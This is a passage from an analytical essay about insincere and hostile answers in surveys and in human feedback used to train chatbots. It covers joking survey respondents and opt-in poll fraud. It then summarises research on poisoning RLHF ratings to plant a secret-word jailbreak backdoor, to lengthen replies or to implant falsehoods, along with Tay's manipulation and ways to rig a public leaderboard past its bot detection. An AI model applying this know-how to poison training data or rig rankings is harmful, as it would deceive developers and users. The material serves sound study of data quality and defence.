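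Cimpian, Timmer and Kim (2025), in *Guidance and Considerations When Performing Data‐Validity Checks*, replied to another group of critics, who had applied a newer version of the method differently. Cimpian and colleagues advise researchers to think about respondents' likely motives, choose screener items carefully and consider what it means when screening changes nothing. They also acknowledge that the new method's ease of use has disadvantages. The critics are right that choosing different items may remove different people, and neither side can settle the dispute without checking the answers against something outside the survey.

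Two researchers looked for jokers among Add Health's same-sex-attracted respondents after other scholars had suggested that many of them were pretending. They report in The Conversation's *Are jokesters screwing up our data on gay teenagers* that more than 98% of young people told the truth, and that lesbian, gay and bisexual youth were no more likely than anyone else to give mischievous answers. The 98% figure is only limited reassurance, since 1% of pupils was enough to ruin the result in the district of 10,000. The similar rates across groups matter more, because jokers who are spread evenly between groups do not inflate the difference between them in this way. Phillips and colleagues suggest that surveys at home may attract fewer jokers than those in a classroom full of friends.

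A pupil from Ohio told MPR News in *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014) that some pupils joked through an entire school survey on bullying and drugs, and said afterwards that they had made up particular answers. This is some direct evidence that mischievous respondents exist, though one pupil's recollection cannot show how common they are.

### Lizard people and survey trolls

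Adults also give joke answers. In a 2013 American poll, 4% of respondents said that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. In *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, Alexander (2013) argued that some had probably pressed the wrong key, some were going along with the pollster, and others were annoyed at the call or enjoyed causing trouble. The essay popularized the phrase "Lizardman's constant" for the few percent of people who will say yes to anything. Alexander also suggested including a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtracting the share of people who say yes from the other results.

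The idea is useful, but the figure varies. John Kerr, Mathew Marques and Matt Williams asked 810 New Zealanders whether the Canadian army was secretly breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Their Open Forum article, *Do 300,000 Kiwis really believe Canada is building an army of mutant super‑raccoons?*, reports that 7.2% said this was probably or definitely true. At the end of the survey, 8.3% admitted that they had joked, trolled or otherwise answered insincerely. Some people were in both groups, which together made up 13.3% of the sample.

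In the full sample, 6.5% agreed that governments were hiding a link between 5G phone networks and the coronavirus. Without the suspected jokers, this fell to 2.7%. About 53 respondents endorsed the theory, and roughly 34 of them, nearly two-thirds, were among the 108 who had endorsed the raccoons or admitted to insincerity. Subtracting a flat 7.2% would have given a negative number of believers, so it is safer to identify the suspicious respondents than to subtract a constant.

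Kerr and colleagues also checked whether removing the jokers changed familiar findings about conspiracy believers. It made little difference to the broad relationships they tested, including the finding that people who endorse such theories tend to see the world as dangerous. Jokers had inflated the number of believers without changing much of what researchers had learned about them, which gives the first view some support.

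American political scientists call similar behavior survey trolling. In *Why So Serious?*, Lopez and Hillygus (2018) studied people who give answers because they find them funny. Sunshine Hillygus told Undark (*Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*) that trolls made up more than half of those who claimed to believe in conspiracies such as Pizzagate, a false story about child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria. Unlike satisficing, trolling takes some effort, because a troll has to read a bizarre claim to see why it is funny, while a careless person might tick "yes" beside it by accident.

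That makes trolls hard to catch with a simple attention check. In *Challenges To Measuring Public Opinion*, Lopez (2022) excluded people who failed one, then tested whether promising to take the survey seriously changed how the remaining 1,987 answered. Some initialed the promise, some ticked a box, and the rest promised nothing. Ticking the box slightly reduced how much joking people later admitted to. Neither promise reduced stated belief in most of the 11 conspiracy theories. One explanation is that most of the stated beliefs were genuine, but Lopez is cautious about this because a tick or an initial may be too weak to stop someone who is enjoying the joke.

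### Did 4% of Americans drink bleach?

In June 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a survey about cleaning during the pandemic. About 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid COVID-19. The shares for soapy water and household cleaner were the same. Four percent of the country's population is more than ten million people.

In *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023), Litman, Rosen and colleagues repeated the survey with the same questions and supplier of respondents, but added checks. They asked people to match related words, which tests attention and basic English. They also asked questions to which nobody could truthfully answer yes. In their first sample of 600 people, 5.8% said they had suffered a *fatal* heart attack, and 11.9% claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", which is not a word.

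The new surveys produced the same 4% figures. In the second sample, 55 of 688 people reported swallowing or gargling at least one of the three products. Forty-three of them had failed the checks. The researchers asked the other 12 whether they had meant to say yes, and only three said they had. Two of those three said it had happened by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the experience as "YXgyvuguhih".

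Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents account for every report of deliberate drinking. That conclusion depends on the follow-up questions as well as the ordinary checks. In the first sample, which had no follow-up questions, 1.3% of people who passed every check still said they had swallowed or gargled one of the products. The strict checks also led the researchers to class 23% of the first sample and 33% of the second as problematic. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which built its own screening tool with the same word-matching method. Still, anyone can judge the open-ended answers, and none gave a believable account of drinking cleaner to prevent infection.

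The study also showed that people who answer at random make rare behavior look more common and common behavior look less common, because they pull every figure towards the middle. Problematic respondents were about three times as likely as others to report using cleaner on their skin, but 8 to 29 times as likely to report drinking or gargling bleach. They were also less likely to report ordinary extra cleaning, which most careful respondents had done.

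Other people say yes to everything, which can make unrelated things look related. Among problematic respondents in the first sample, dangerous cleaning explained 27% of the variation in reported symptoms such as headaches and nausea. It explained 3.5% among everyone else, and almost nothing in the second sample. A researcher who pooled all the respondents might have published a health warning based largely on people who were answering "yes" to every question.

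### Submarine licences and the Holocaust poll

The most striking recent cases involve opt-in polls, which recruit people through online advertisements and usually pay them in cash or points. Pew Research Center (2024) describes a 2022 test in which it asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of respondents who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. The true figure for Americans rounds to zero, so at least about a quarter of the apparently Hispanic respondents gave a false answer.

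In December 2023 *The Economist* and the polling firm YouGov published an opt-in poll, reported internationally, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question, in the same words, of a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. Opposition to legal abortion among young adults was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's. Many young people sincerely oppose abortion, so enough false answers can badly distort estimates of common opinions as well as rare ones.

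YouGov later found that its team had relaxed quality standards for people under 30 to get enough of them. Its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the firm should have excluded about half the group. If the honest half agreed with the statement at Pew's rate of 3%, about 37% of the other half would have had to agree for the total to reach 20%. That rate is plausible for people who tick boxes without reading. *The Economist* added an editor's note about Pew's study but left the article otherwise unchanged.

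Pew suspects that these people are motivated more by rewards than by mischief, so it would be wrong to count them all as jokers. Pew defines bogus respondents as people who try to complete surveys with as little effort as possible to earn money or other rewards. It thinks some may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions that would otherwise exclude them. Others may tick "yes" to the question about being Hispanic without reading it. Pew admits that the precise reasons are hard to determine.

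A small group can therefore fill up with false members whether people lie for fun or for money. Teenagers looking for a laugh seem to choose identities they find funny, while people looking for a fee choose identities that qualify them for the survey. A check that looks for silly answers may miss someone who is carefully pretending to be eligible.

### What the view predicts for feedback data

None of the people in these studies was rating a chatbot, so the second view is a prediction about feedback data rather than a finding. On this view, a few jokers will not change the results for broad questions, such as whether users prefer clear answers to confusing ones, because those results draw on millions of sincere judgments.

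Jokers should cause trouble where sincere labels are few. Reports of rare harms are the clearest case. Asking raters whether a reply is dangerous is much like asking teenagers whether they use heroin, because the true answer is usually no. If one reply in a thousand is dangerous and raters falsely flag one safe reply in a hundred, false flags will outnumber true ones by about ten to one. Jokers could also hide dangerous replies. Few conversations concern poisons or self-harm, so if jokers seek those topics out, a few of them could outvote the sincere raters there. This is more likely on a public website, where volunteers choose their own prompts, than in a paid project that assigns prompts at random.

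Insincere respondents can also distort the data from small groups of raters. Developers may want to know what doctors, teenagers or speakers of a minority language think of a model's answers, and they may pay extra for people who are hard to find. Responses to the submarine question suggest that people who don't belong to these groups will claim that they do. A developer could then train a model to suit "young Hispanic users" on the answers of people who are neither young nor Hispanic.

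Preference comparisons offer some protection that surveys lack. Random clicks on a pair of replies cancel out, whereas random answers to a yes-or-no question about something rare add mostly false cases. A reward model also learns from many related comparisons, so a distortion on one topic could fade or spread to others. The New Zealand survey gives some reason for optimism, since its jokers more than doubled the apparent support for one theory but left the general patterns largely intact. Even so, a developer who wants to know how a model handles rare and dangerous requests will need to check the few labels about those requests as well as the general patterns.

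## Third view: insincere feedback should be treated as an attack

People who hold the third view worry about raters who lie to change how a system behaves, unlike a teenager who falsely claims to have an artificial limb. They borrow computer security's rule of judging a system by the worst person it lets in. The average rater's honesty matters little under this rule, because an attacker decides where the false answers go. If one of a million people rating a chatbot is hostile, the developer should ask how many ratings that person can submit, from how many accounts, and whether they can choose the subject.

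### Tay

The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) records. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, and it reappeared briefly a week later. Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets in total, according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016).

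Much of what users did was simple. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user told it to repeat the remark, and it did. Others got it to caption photographs of Hitler. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some vulgarity filters, but these evidently did not cover much.

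A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, then apologized and wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Critics answered that Microsoft had put an easily abused bot on a site well known for harassment.

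It is much less clear that those users taught Tay anything. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) treats the incident as a real case of poisoned training, but adds that it yielded little technical information. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay was mostly parroting. It cites The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied users. Copying a sentence on request requires no learning. Some offensive tweets were not copies, including an answer that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler, but Microsoft had built Tay partly from public data, so that answer may not have come from the day's trolls.

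No one was rating Tay's replies, either. The episode is good evidence that people will gang up on a public chatbot for fun, but it does little to show that they can retrain one.

Weeks and colleagues tested the retraining directly. They took two small chatbots, used other programs to play the users, made some of the conversations abusive, and retrained the chatbots on the users' side of the conversations. When 1% of conversations contained abuse, at most 0.2% of the chatbots' replies to ordinary messages were toxic. Their replies to abusive messages changed more. In the weaker chatbot, up to 14% of these were toxic, compared with under 1% before. When 30% of conversations contained abuse, 22% of the weaker chatbot's replies to ordinary messages were toxic, compared with 8% for the other chatbot, whose makers had trained it on carefully chosen conversations that showed traits such as empathy.

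Filtering out toxic messages before retraining worked well until attackers reworded their abuse to get past the filter. For the weaker chatbot, the filter cut toxic replies to abusive messages from 61% to 6%, but rewording raised them to 37%.

### Attacks through ratings

An attacker in RLHF acts through the judgments they submit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists poisoning by individual raters among the method's problems. RLHF needs many raters, so a few may be compromised. Some projects also let raters discuss anything they like with the model before judging its replies, so a hostile rater can choose the subject.

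Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF. They say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are. They also expect companies to cut costs by using free feedback from their own users, and this feedback could be biased or poisoned.

Three experiments give some idea of how feasible such attacks are. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether raters could plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to make a model long-winded, which costs money because companies commonly charge by length. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gave its attacker only the access an ordinary user has.

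| Experiment | Question | Attacker's access | Share of labels changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Can raters plant a secret word that unlocks harmful replies? | Writes prompts and judges the replies | 0.5% | Reward model prefers harmful replies when the word appears |
| | | | About 5% | Finished chatbot gives harmful replies when the word appears |
| Wang and colleagues | Can false labels make replies longer? | Chooses which labels to flip from the whole dataset | 5% | Longer replies than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
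| Hillel and colleagues | Can a user plant false claims by voting? | Types prompts and votes on the model's own replies | 10% | False claim chosen on 51% to 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5% |

Rando and Tramèr altered labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data. A smaller reward model trained on the clean data scored the safer reply higher about 73% of the time. With 212 false labels, or 0.5% of the total, this fell to about 42% on prompts containing a secret word. Accuracy on prompts without the word was about 74%, so a developer who checked only ordinary prompts would not have noticed the drop.

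Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was much harder and took about 5% of the labels, or roughly 2,100. One reason is that the attacker can mislabel replies while the developer is collecting ratings, but has no control over the later stage, when the reward model scores new replies. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some sabotage because it has to tolerate honest disagreement between raters, which lends some support to the first view. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. However, 3% was enough when the reinforcement learning ran for twice as long, or when all the false labels concerned murder, though the murder backdoor did not extend far beyond that topic.

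Wang and colleagues' result on longer replies depends heavily on the attacker's access. Their attacker searched 330,000 comparisons for labels that, if flipped, would do most to reward length while doing little damage to the safety training. When the same number of labels were flipped at random among pairs in which the longer reply had lost, the poisoned model gave the longer reply on only 57% of prompts, not much more than the half expected from two equally wordy models. The targeted attack was also harder to notice, because it raised harmful replies from 7.4% to 9.9%, while the random flips raised them to 13.7%.

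An ordinary contractor sees only their assigned pairs and could not make this selection, but someone who handles the whole dataset could. The experiment is therefore more relevant to whether data suppliers can be trusted than to mischievous respondents.

Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who prompts a model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes that statement, but cannot write the model's replies. They trained a model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile. On questions with two possible answers, it chose a false claim about an imaginary animal 51% of the time, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version seems to have brought the model's answers to about chance rather than making it favor the false claim. An attack with false financial headlines worked better, raising the rate from 34% to 81%.

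These effects nearly vanished when the model had to answer in its own words. It went back to what it had said before the attack. Even when half of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its answers about the planted falsehood repeated it. With the original 200 hostile ratings, however, 60% of the model's open-ended programming solutions contained the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a bad habit it already has than to teach it something that contradicts what it knows.

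They used a training method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When they repeated the test of false facts with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, they reported effects of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable, but the effects look much weaker.

### How many labels an attacker needs

Suppose a developer trains on a million ratings. If 5% of them must be false for an attack to work, the attacker has to submit 50,000 ratings, which takes 500 days at 100 a day. If a fixed number such as 100 is enough regardless of the dataset's size, the attack takes one day, and collecting more honest data does not help.

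Hillel and colleagues found evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of hostile ratings rather than a fixed share of the data. When they mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They attribute this to the hostile ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and so do little to counteract them. Rando and Tramèr found that training on the same 3% of false labels twice produced a weaker backdoor than training on 5% once. They took this to suggest that the share of false labels matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees.

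Both may be right, because the attacks differ in scope. Few honest users ask about any particular false headline, so honest feedback doesn't outweigh the attacker's. A backdoor that works on every harmful request has to overcome thousands of honest labels that reward refusal. This fits the point about rare subjects in the second view, except that an attacker can look for them on purpose.

A real developer might not accept the false labels. Rando and Tramèr assumed that there were no quality checks and that one person writes the prompt and judges the replies, as in Anthropic's original project. An easy precaution would be to give these jobs to different people, so that a hostile judge could no longer choose the subject. In a paid project, supplying 5% of the labels would probably take a group of raters or someone at the vendor.

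Ratings from ordinary users are easier to poison, since anyone can open an account. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that a developer may use such ratings in training and misjudge their effect. But Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. None of the three experiments involved a real attacker or retrained a commercial chatbot, and the models the researchers retrained had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments make narrow sabotage of unfiltered user feedback look plausible, but they don't show that anyone has done it.

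### Rigging a public ranking

A public leaderboard is a more tempting target because a developer gains from a high position and the attacker doesn't need to understand anyone's training process. Arena's main protection is blind voting, in which the site chooses the two models that visitors see and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) adds that the site changes how often each model appears as it adds and removes models.

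Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much bad voting the ranking could stand. They took 55,000 votes that the site had published, treated them as honest, and replaced some of them. Their summary says that 10% of poor votes, whether careless or hostile, can move a model by up to five places. Their detailed results for three models show a larger effect for hostile votes:

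| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved one model up and another down, and left the third where it was. That looks like chance movement among closely matched models, especially as the three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. Collecting more votes should reduce this effect. The hostile votes moved all three models up, and more votes would not help if the attacker's share stayed the same. Ten percent is a large share for an attacker on a site that had collected about two million votes by October 2024. Zhao and colleagues justify the figure by noting that the site shows new models more often, so an attacker would have more chances to vote for one.

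Blind voting is also less of an obstacle to a developer than to a casual fan, because a developer has access to its model's internal probabilities. With that access, Zhao and colleagues could recognize a model's replies 91% to 100% of the time, while wrongly attributing 10% to 13% of other models' replies to it.

In 2024 the site already used commercial tools to detect bots, limited daily votes from each internet address, removed very common prompts and compared each user's votes with past voting patterns. In October of that year, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the bot detection, all ties to avoid favoring any model. A fifth of the replies they received came from a family of models that its developer released two days later. Anyone who knew in advance that unreleased models were being tested would have known when to vote.

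*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises the same concern, noting that the site told developers when testing of their models began and which aliases the models had. It also cites other 2025 research that found several voting strategies that could inflate a model's rank. These findings have not driven people away from the leaderboard, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* still described as widely cited in November 2026. Zhao and colleagues' live test is two years old and can't show whether the same automation would work today.

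Removing hostile votes afterwards is difficult because honest people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and as much time as they wanted. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27. An attacker's votes on such questions look much like everyone else's. Zhao and colleagues think comparing a user's overall ranking of models with other people's is more promising than checking single votes.

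### Can jokers act together without a plan?

All the attacks on ratings described above assume that someone directs the false labels towards one goal. Most pranksters aren't organized in this way. One rewards rude replies, another rewards nonsense, and a third quits after two clicks. According to this objection, people who hold the security view are wrong to take the same precautions against scattered pranksters, whose answers would partly cancel out, as they would against a rare, competent saboteur.

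The case of Tay suggests that a shared joke can lead thousands of strangers to give the same answers, which then add up much as one attacker's would. According to BuzzFeed News, more people joined in when they noticed that Tay would say almost anything, and word then spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Neff and Nagy cite a reporter who found people on those boards sharing screenshots and explaining how they had got Tay to repeat racist statements. Microsoft called this coordinated, but it sounds more like many people copying a trick that worked. Something similar happened to Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose bot learned from its earlier conversations. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* reports that the bot started to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit.

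This kind of joke needs an audience, though. The users who attacked Tay saw the result within seconds and could show it to their friends. A thumbs-up in a private chat has no visible effect, and a contractor who picks the funnier reply has nobody to share the joke with. Neff and Nagy point out that XiaoIce, Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, had 20 million registered users on less public networks and by all accounts worked much better. Spontaneous coordination is therefore a more serious risk for public leaderboards and for bots that learn from public conversations than for paid comparisons. In a paid project, the developer has more reason to worry about a saboteur who doesn't need an audience.

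## Fourth view: most odd answers are dissent or the lack of an opinion

People who hold the fourth view think most odd answers come from raters who had no opinion to report or who sincerely hold an opinion that few others share. These raters are neither joking nor cheating, so on this view it is usually a mistake to treat an odd answer as false, as the first three views do. A developer who looks for jokers is likely to flag these raters too.

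How a developer should treat an odd answer depends on which explanation applies. Deleting the answer loses nothing if the respondent had no opinion, but it makes the data less accurate if the respondent was dissenting.

### Answering without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many answers were non-attitudes, picked more or less at random by people who had no real view but wanted to oblige the interviewer.

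These people might instead have changed their minds, so Converse compared how well their first and second answers predicted their third. If opinions change gradually, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. The first answers predicted it just as well, which is what we would expect if some people never change and the rest answer at random each time. Suppose that 30% of people hold firm views and 70% pick a side at random. Half of the second group will pick the same side twice by chance, so 30% + 35% = 65% of people will look consistent. Answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, fitted this model almost perfectly, but answers to the others fitted less well.

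Other political scientists objected. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamined the same surveys and rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a real attitude can vary over time. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people's views were stable and that vague questions made their answers vary.

*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) reports on interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. Interviewers asked them three policy questions and what was on their minds. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, including the least informed. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds of people raised points on both sides of an issue. Zaller and Feldman think that people hold partly conflicting ideas and answer according to how they understand the question that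 day. If so, a person who switches sides may have several conflicting opinions rather than no opinion.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have a similar idea, which Paul Slovic called the construction of preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain it, people often have no ready-made ranking to report, so they build one when asked, using whatever seems relevant at the time. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. A rater judging the two replies to the panicking speaker might sincerely choose the warm one when thinking first about comfort, and on another day sincerely choose the blunt one when thinking about getting the speech done.

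Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found signs of this in judgments of chatbot replies. They had 33 raters from a graduate computer science course judge pairs of replies both by scoring each reply separately and by choosing the better one. Across 720 pairs, the two methods gave the same result for the same rater only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie under one method, but in 12% of cases the rater's preference reversed.

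Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty online raters chose between pairs of replies and explained their choices. Four times per rater, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. The raters missed 91% of these swaps. One rater rejected a reply that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

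The page did not show the other reply, so some raters may have forgotten their choice or trusted the page over their memory. Some of their explanations still fitted the reply they had originally chosen, and 40% of the raters showed some awareness of the trick. The experiment shows that raters hold many of these preferences loosely, but they may still have had preferences when they chose.

### Four kinds of answer

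Ghafouri and colleagues bring this research to human feedback. They sort answers into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | Wildly different scores for the same trivial content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
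| Constructed preference | A preference put together on the spot | Different scores when the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Careless reading or confusion about the task | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, though perhaps not a settled one | Similar scores at different times and with different wording | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

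The classification has no category for jokers or saboteurs, so their answers would end up in one of these four.

Testing this requires data in which the same person judged the same thing more than once, which most feedback datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that come close. In PRISM, people from a range of cultures talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

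In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. The scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of these pairs. But the two replies differed in about half of the 136, so those raters may have had good reason to score them differently. The researchers then kept only exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and model. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average.

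They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second.

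The 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked these 44 cases for their conflicting scores. They classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and other small talk as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight about facts, but none of the other 18, which included the four about contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about value judgments, but their clearest non-attitudes concern small talk, where a bad rating probably matters least.

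Nobody asked the "Hello" rater for an explanation either. Someone who was joking or clicking anywhere to finish sooner could have given the same three scores.

No PluriHarms rater saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared similar prompts instead. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On average, raters scored the two versions 80 and 65. That gap counts against the first view, because the wording seems to have pushed many people in the same direction. But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater who knows little about reactors could honestly have thought that one version sounded more dangerous.

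### Inconsistent raters and verdicts on harm

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The less consistent half scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm, and removing them changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. This would matter to a developer who uses such verdicts to decide what a model should refuse.

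The calculation used a different measure of consistency from the one used for "Hello". The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio means the person gives similar scores to everything on a theme.

That definition of consistency is questionable. Suppose a theme has five prompts, three of them fairly innocent. A rater who scores them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100 will tend to look more consistent than one who scores them 10, 10, 20, 80 and 95, even though the second rater may have read more carefully. The second rater's average is also much lower, so the measure could produce part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

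The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 prompts whose verdict changes when only the more consistent half of raters votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. They don't explain how these counts produce the percentage. They also don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random, which would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

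They also found that age, education, politics, psychological measures and other characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, and that the raters did not separate into a reliable group and an unreliable one. This supports the fourth view's main complaint, because a developer can't remove inconsistency by finding a few bad raters if it is spread across ordinary ones.

The samples are small, with 44 repeated ratings in one dataset, 100 raters in the other, and 15 participants in a supplementary survey on wording. Nobody has yet shown that removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

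### Disagreement as information

The other argument concerns raters who have a clear opinion that most other raters don't share. Researchers on pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to reflect people's differing values, hold that a minority judgment can be as real as the majority's. Some propose models that adapt to each user, and others propose reward models that predict the whole spread of opinion about a reply instead of a single score.

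Filtering can erase such a minority while seeming to improve the data. Suppose 70 raters prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker and 30 sincerely prefer the blunt one. The warm reply's share is 70%, and the reward gap is ln(70/30) = 0.85. If a developer removes 20 of the 30 because they disagree with most other raters, the warm reply's share rises to 87.5% and the gap to 1.95. The data look cleaner because raters agree more, but they now misrepresent what people want. Phillips and colleagues made a similar complaint about screening LGBQ teenagers out of school surveys.

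Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. If two people count how often "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may be drawing on their own experience, and a developer should keep both answers. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers who classified television violence pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted.

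Lasting differences between people should leave a pattern in the data. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain pairs of raters consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, though a group of raters with the same bad habit might.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against treating every disagreement as meaningful, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) shows why. Its raters judged how the two sentences in each pair relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and gave a reason for each label. They then reviewed their own labels and one another's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters withdrew labels they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after the peer review. Much of the apparent variety had been error, but of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were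 rejected only in the peer review, so those may include some sincere minority readings.

Changing the task can also change where people disagree. Dsouza and Kovatchev marked the items on which two raters differed sharply, and found mostly different items under separate scoring than under direct comparison, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a disagreement disappears when the developer changes the form of the question, it is weak evidence of a clash of values.

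### Where the two arguments conflict

In principle, a developer can remove inconsistent raters without deleting real opinions, because a dissenter disagrees with other people, whereas a rater with no opinion disagrees with their own earlier answers. The developer could ask some questions twice and keep everyone who answers the same way both times, however unpopular the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

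Repeating questions is an unreliable way to tell raters with weak preferences from raters who answer at random. A rater with a real but weak preference on every pair, who picks the favored reply 75% of the time, has a 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%, chance of giving the same answer twice, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. Over 20 repeats, the first rater will match about 12 or 13 times and the coin-tosser about 10. Roughly a quarter of coin-tossers will match 12 times or more, so a cut-off that removes most coin-tossers will also remove many people with weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such preferences can be worth training on.

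In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tried to interpret disputed items using both agreement between raters and each rater's consistency over time. If raters disagree with one another but each sticks to their own answer, the item probably divides people by perspective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or the work is poor. Sixteen paid raters labeled 200 items that had caused disagreement before, and labeled them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time. Two researchers then judged which items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The approach is sensible, but in this small test the researchers' judgments did not match the agreement scores, and the researchers often disagreed with each other.

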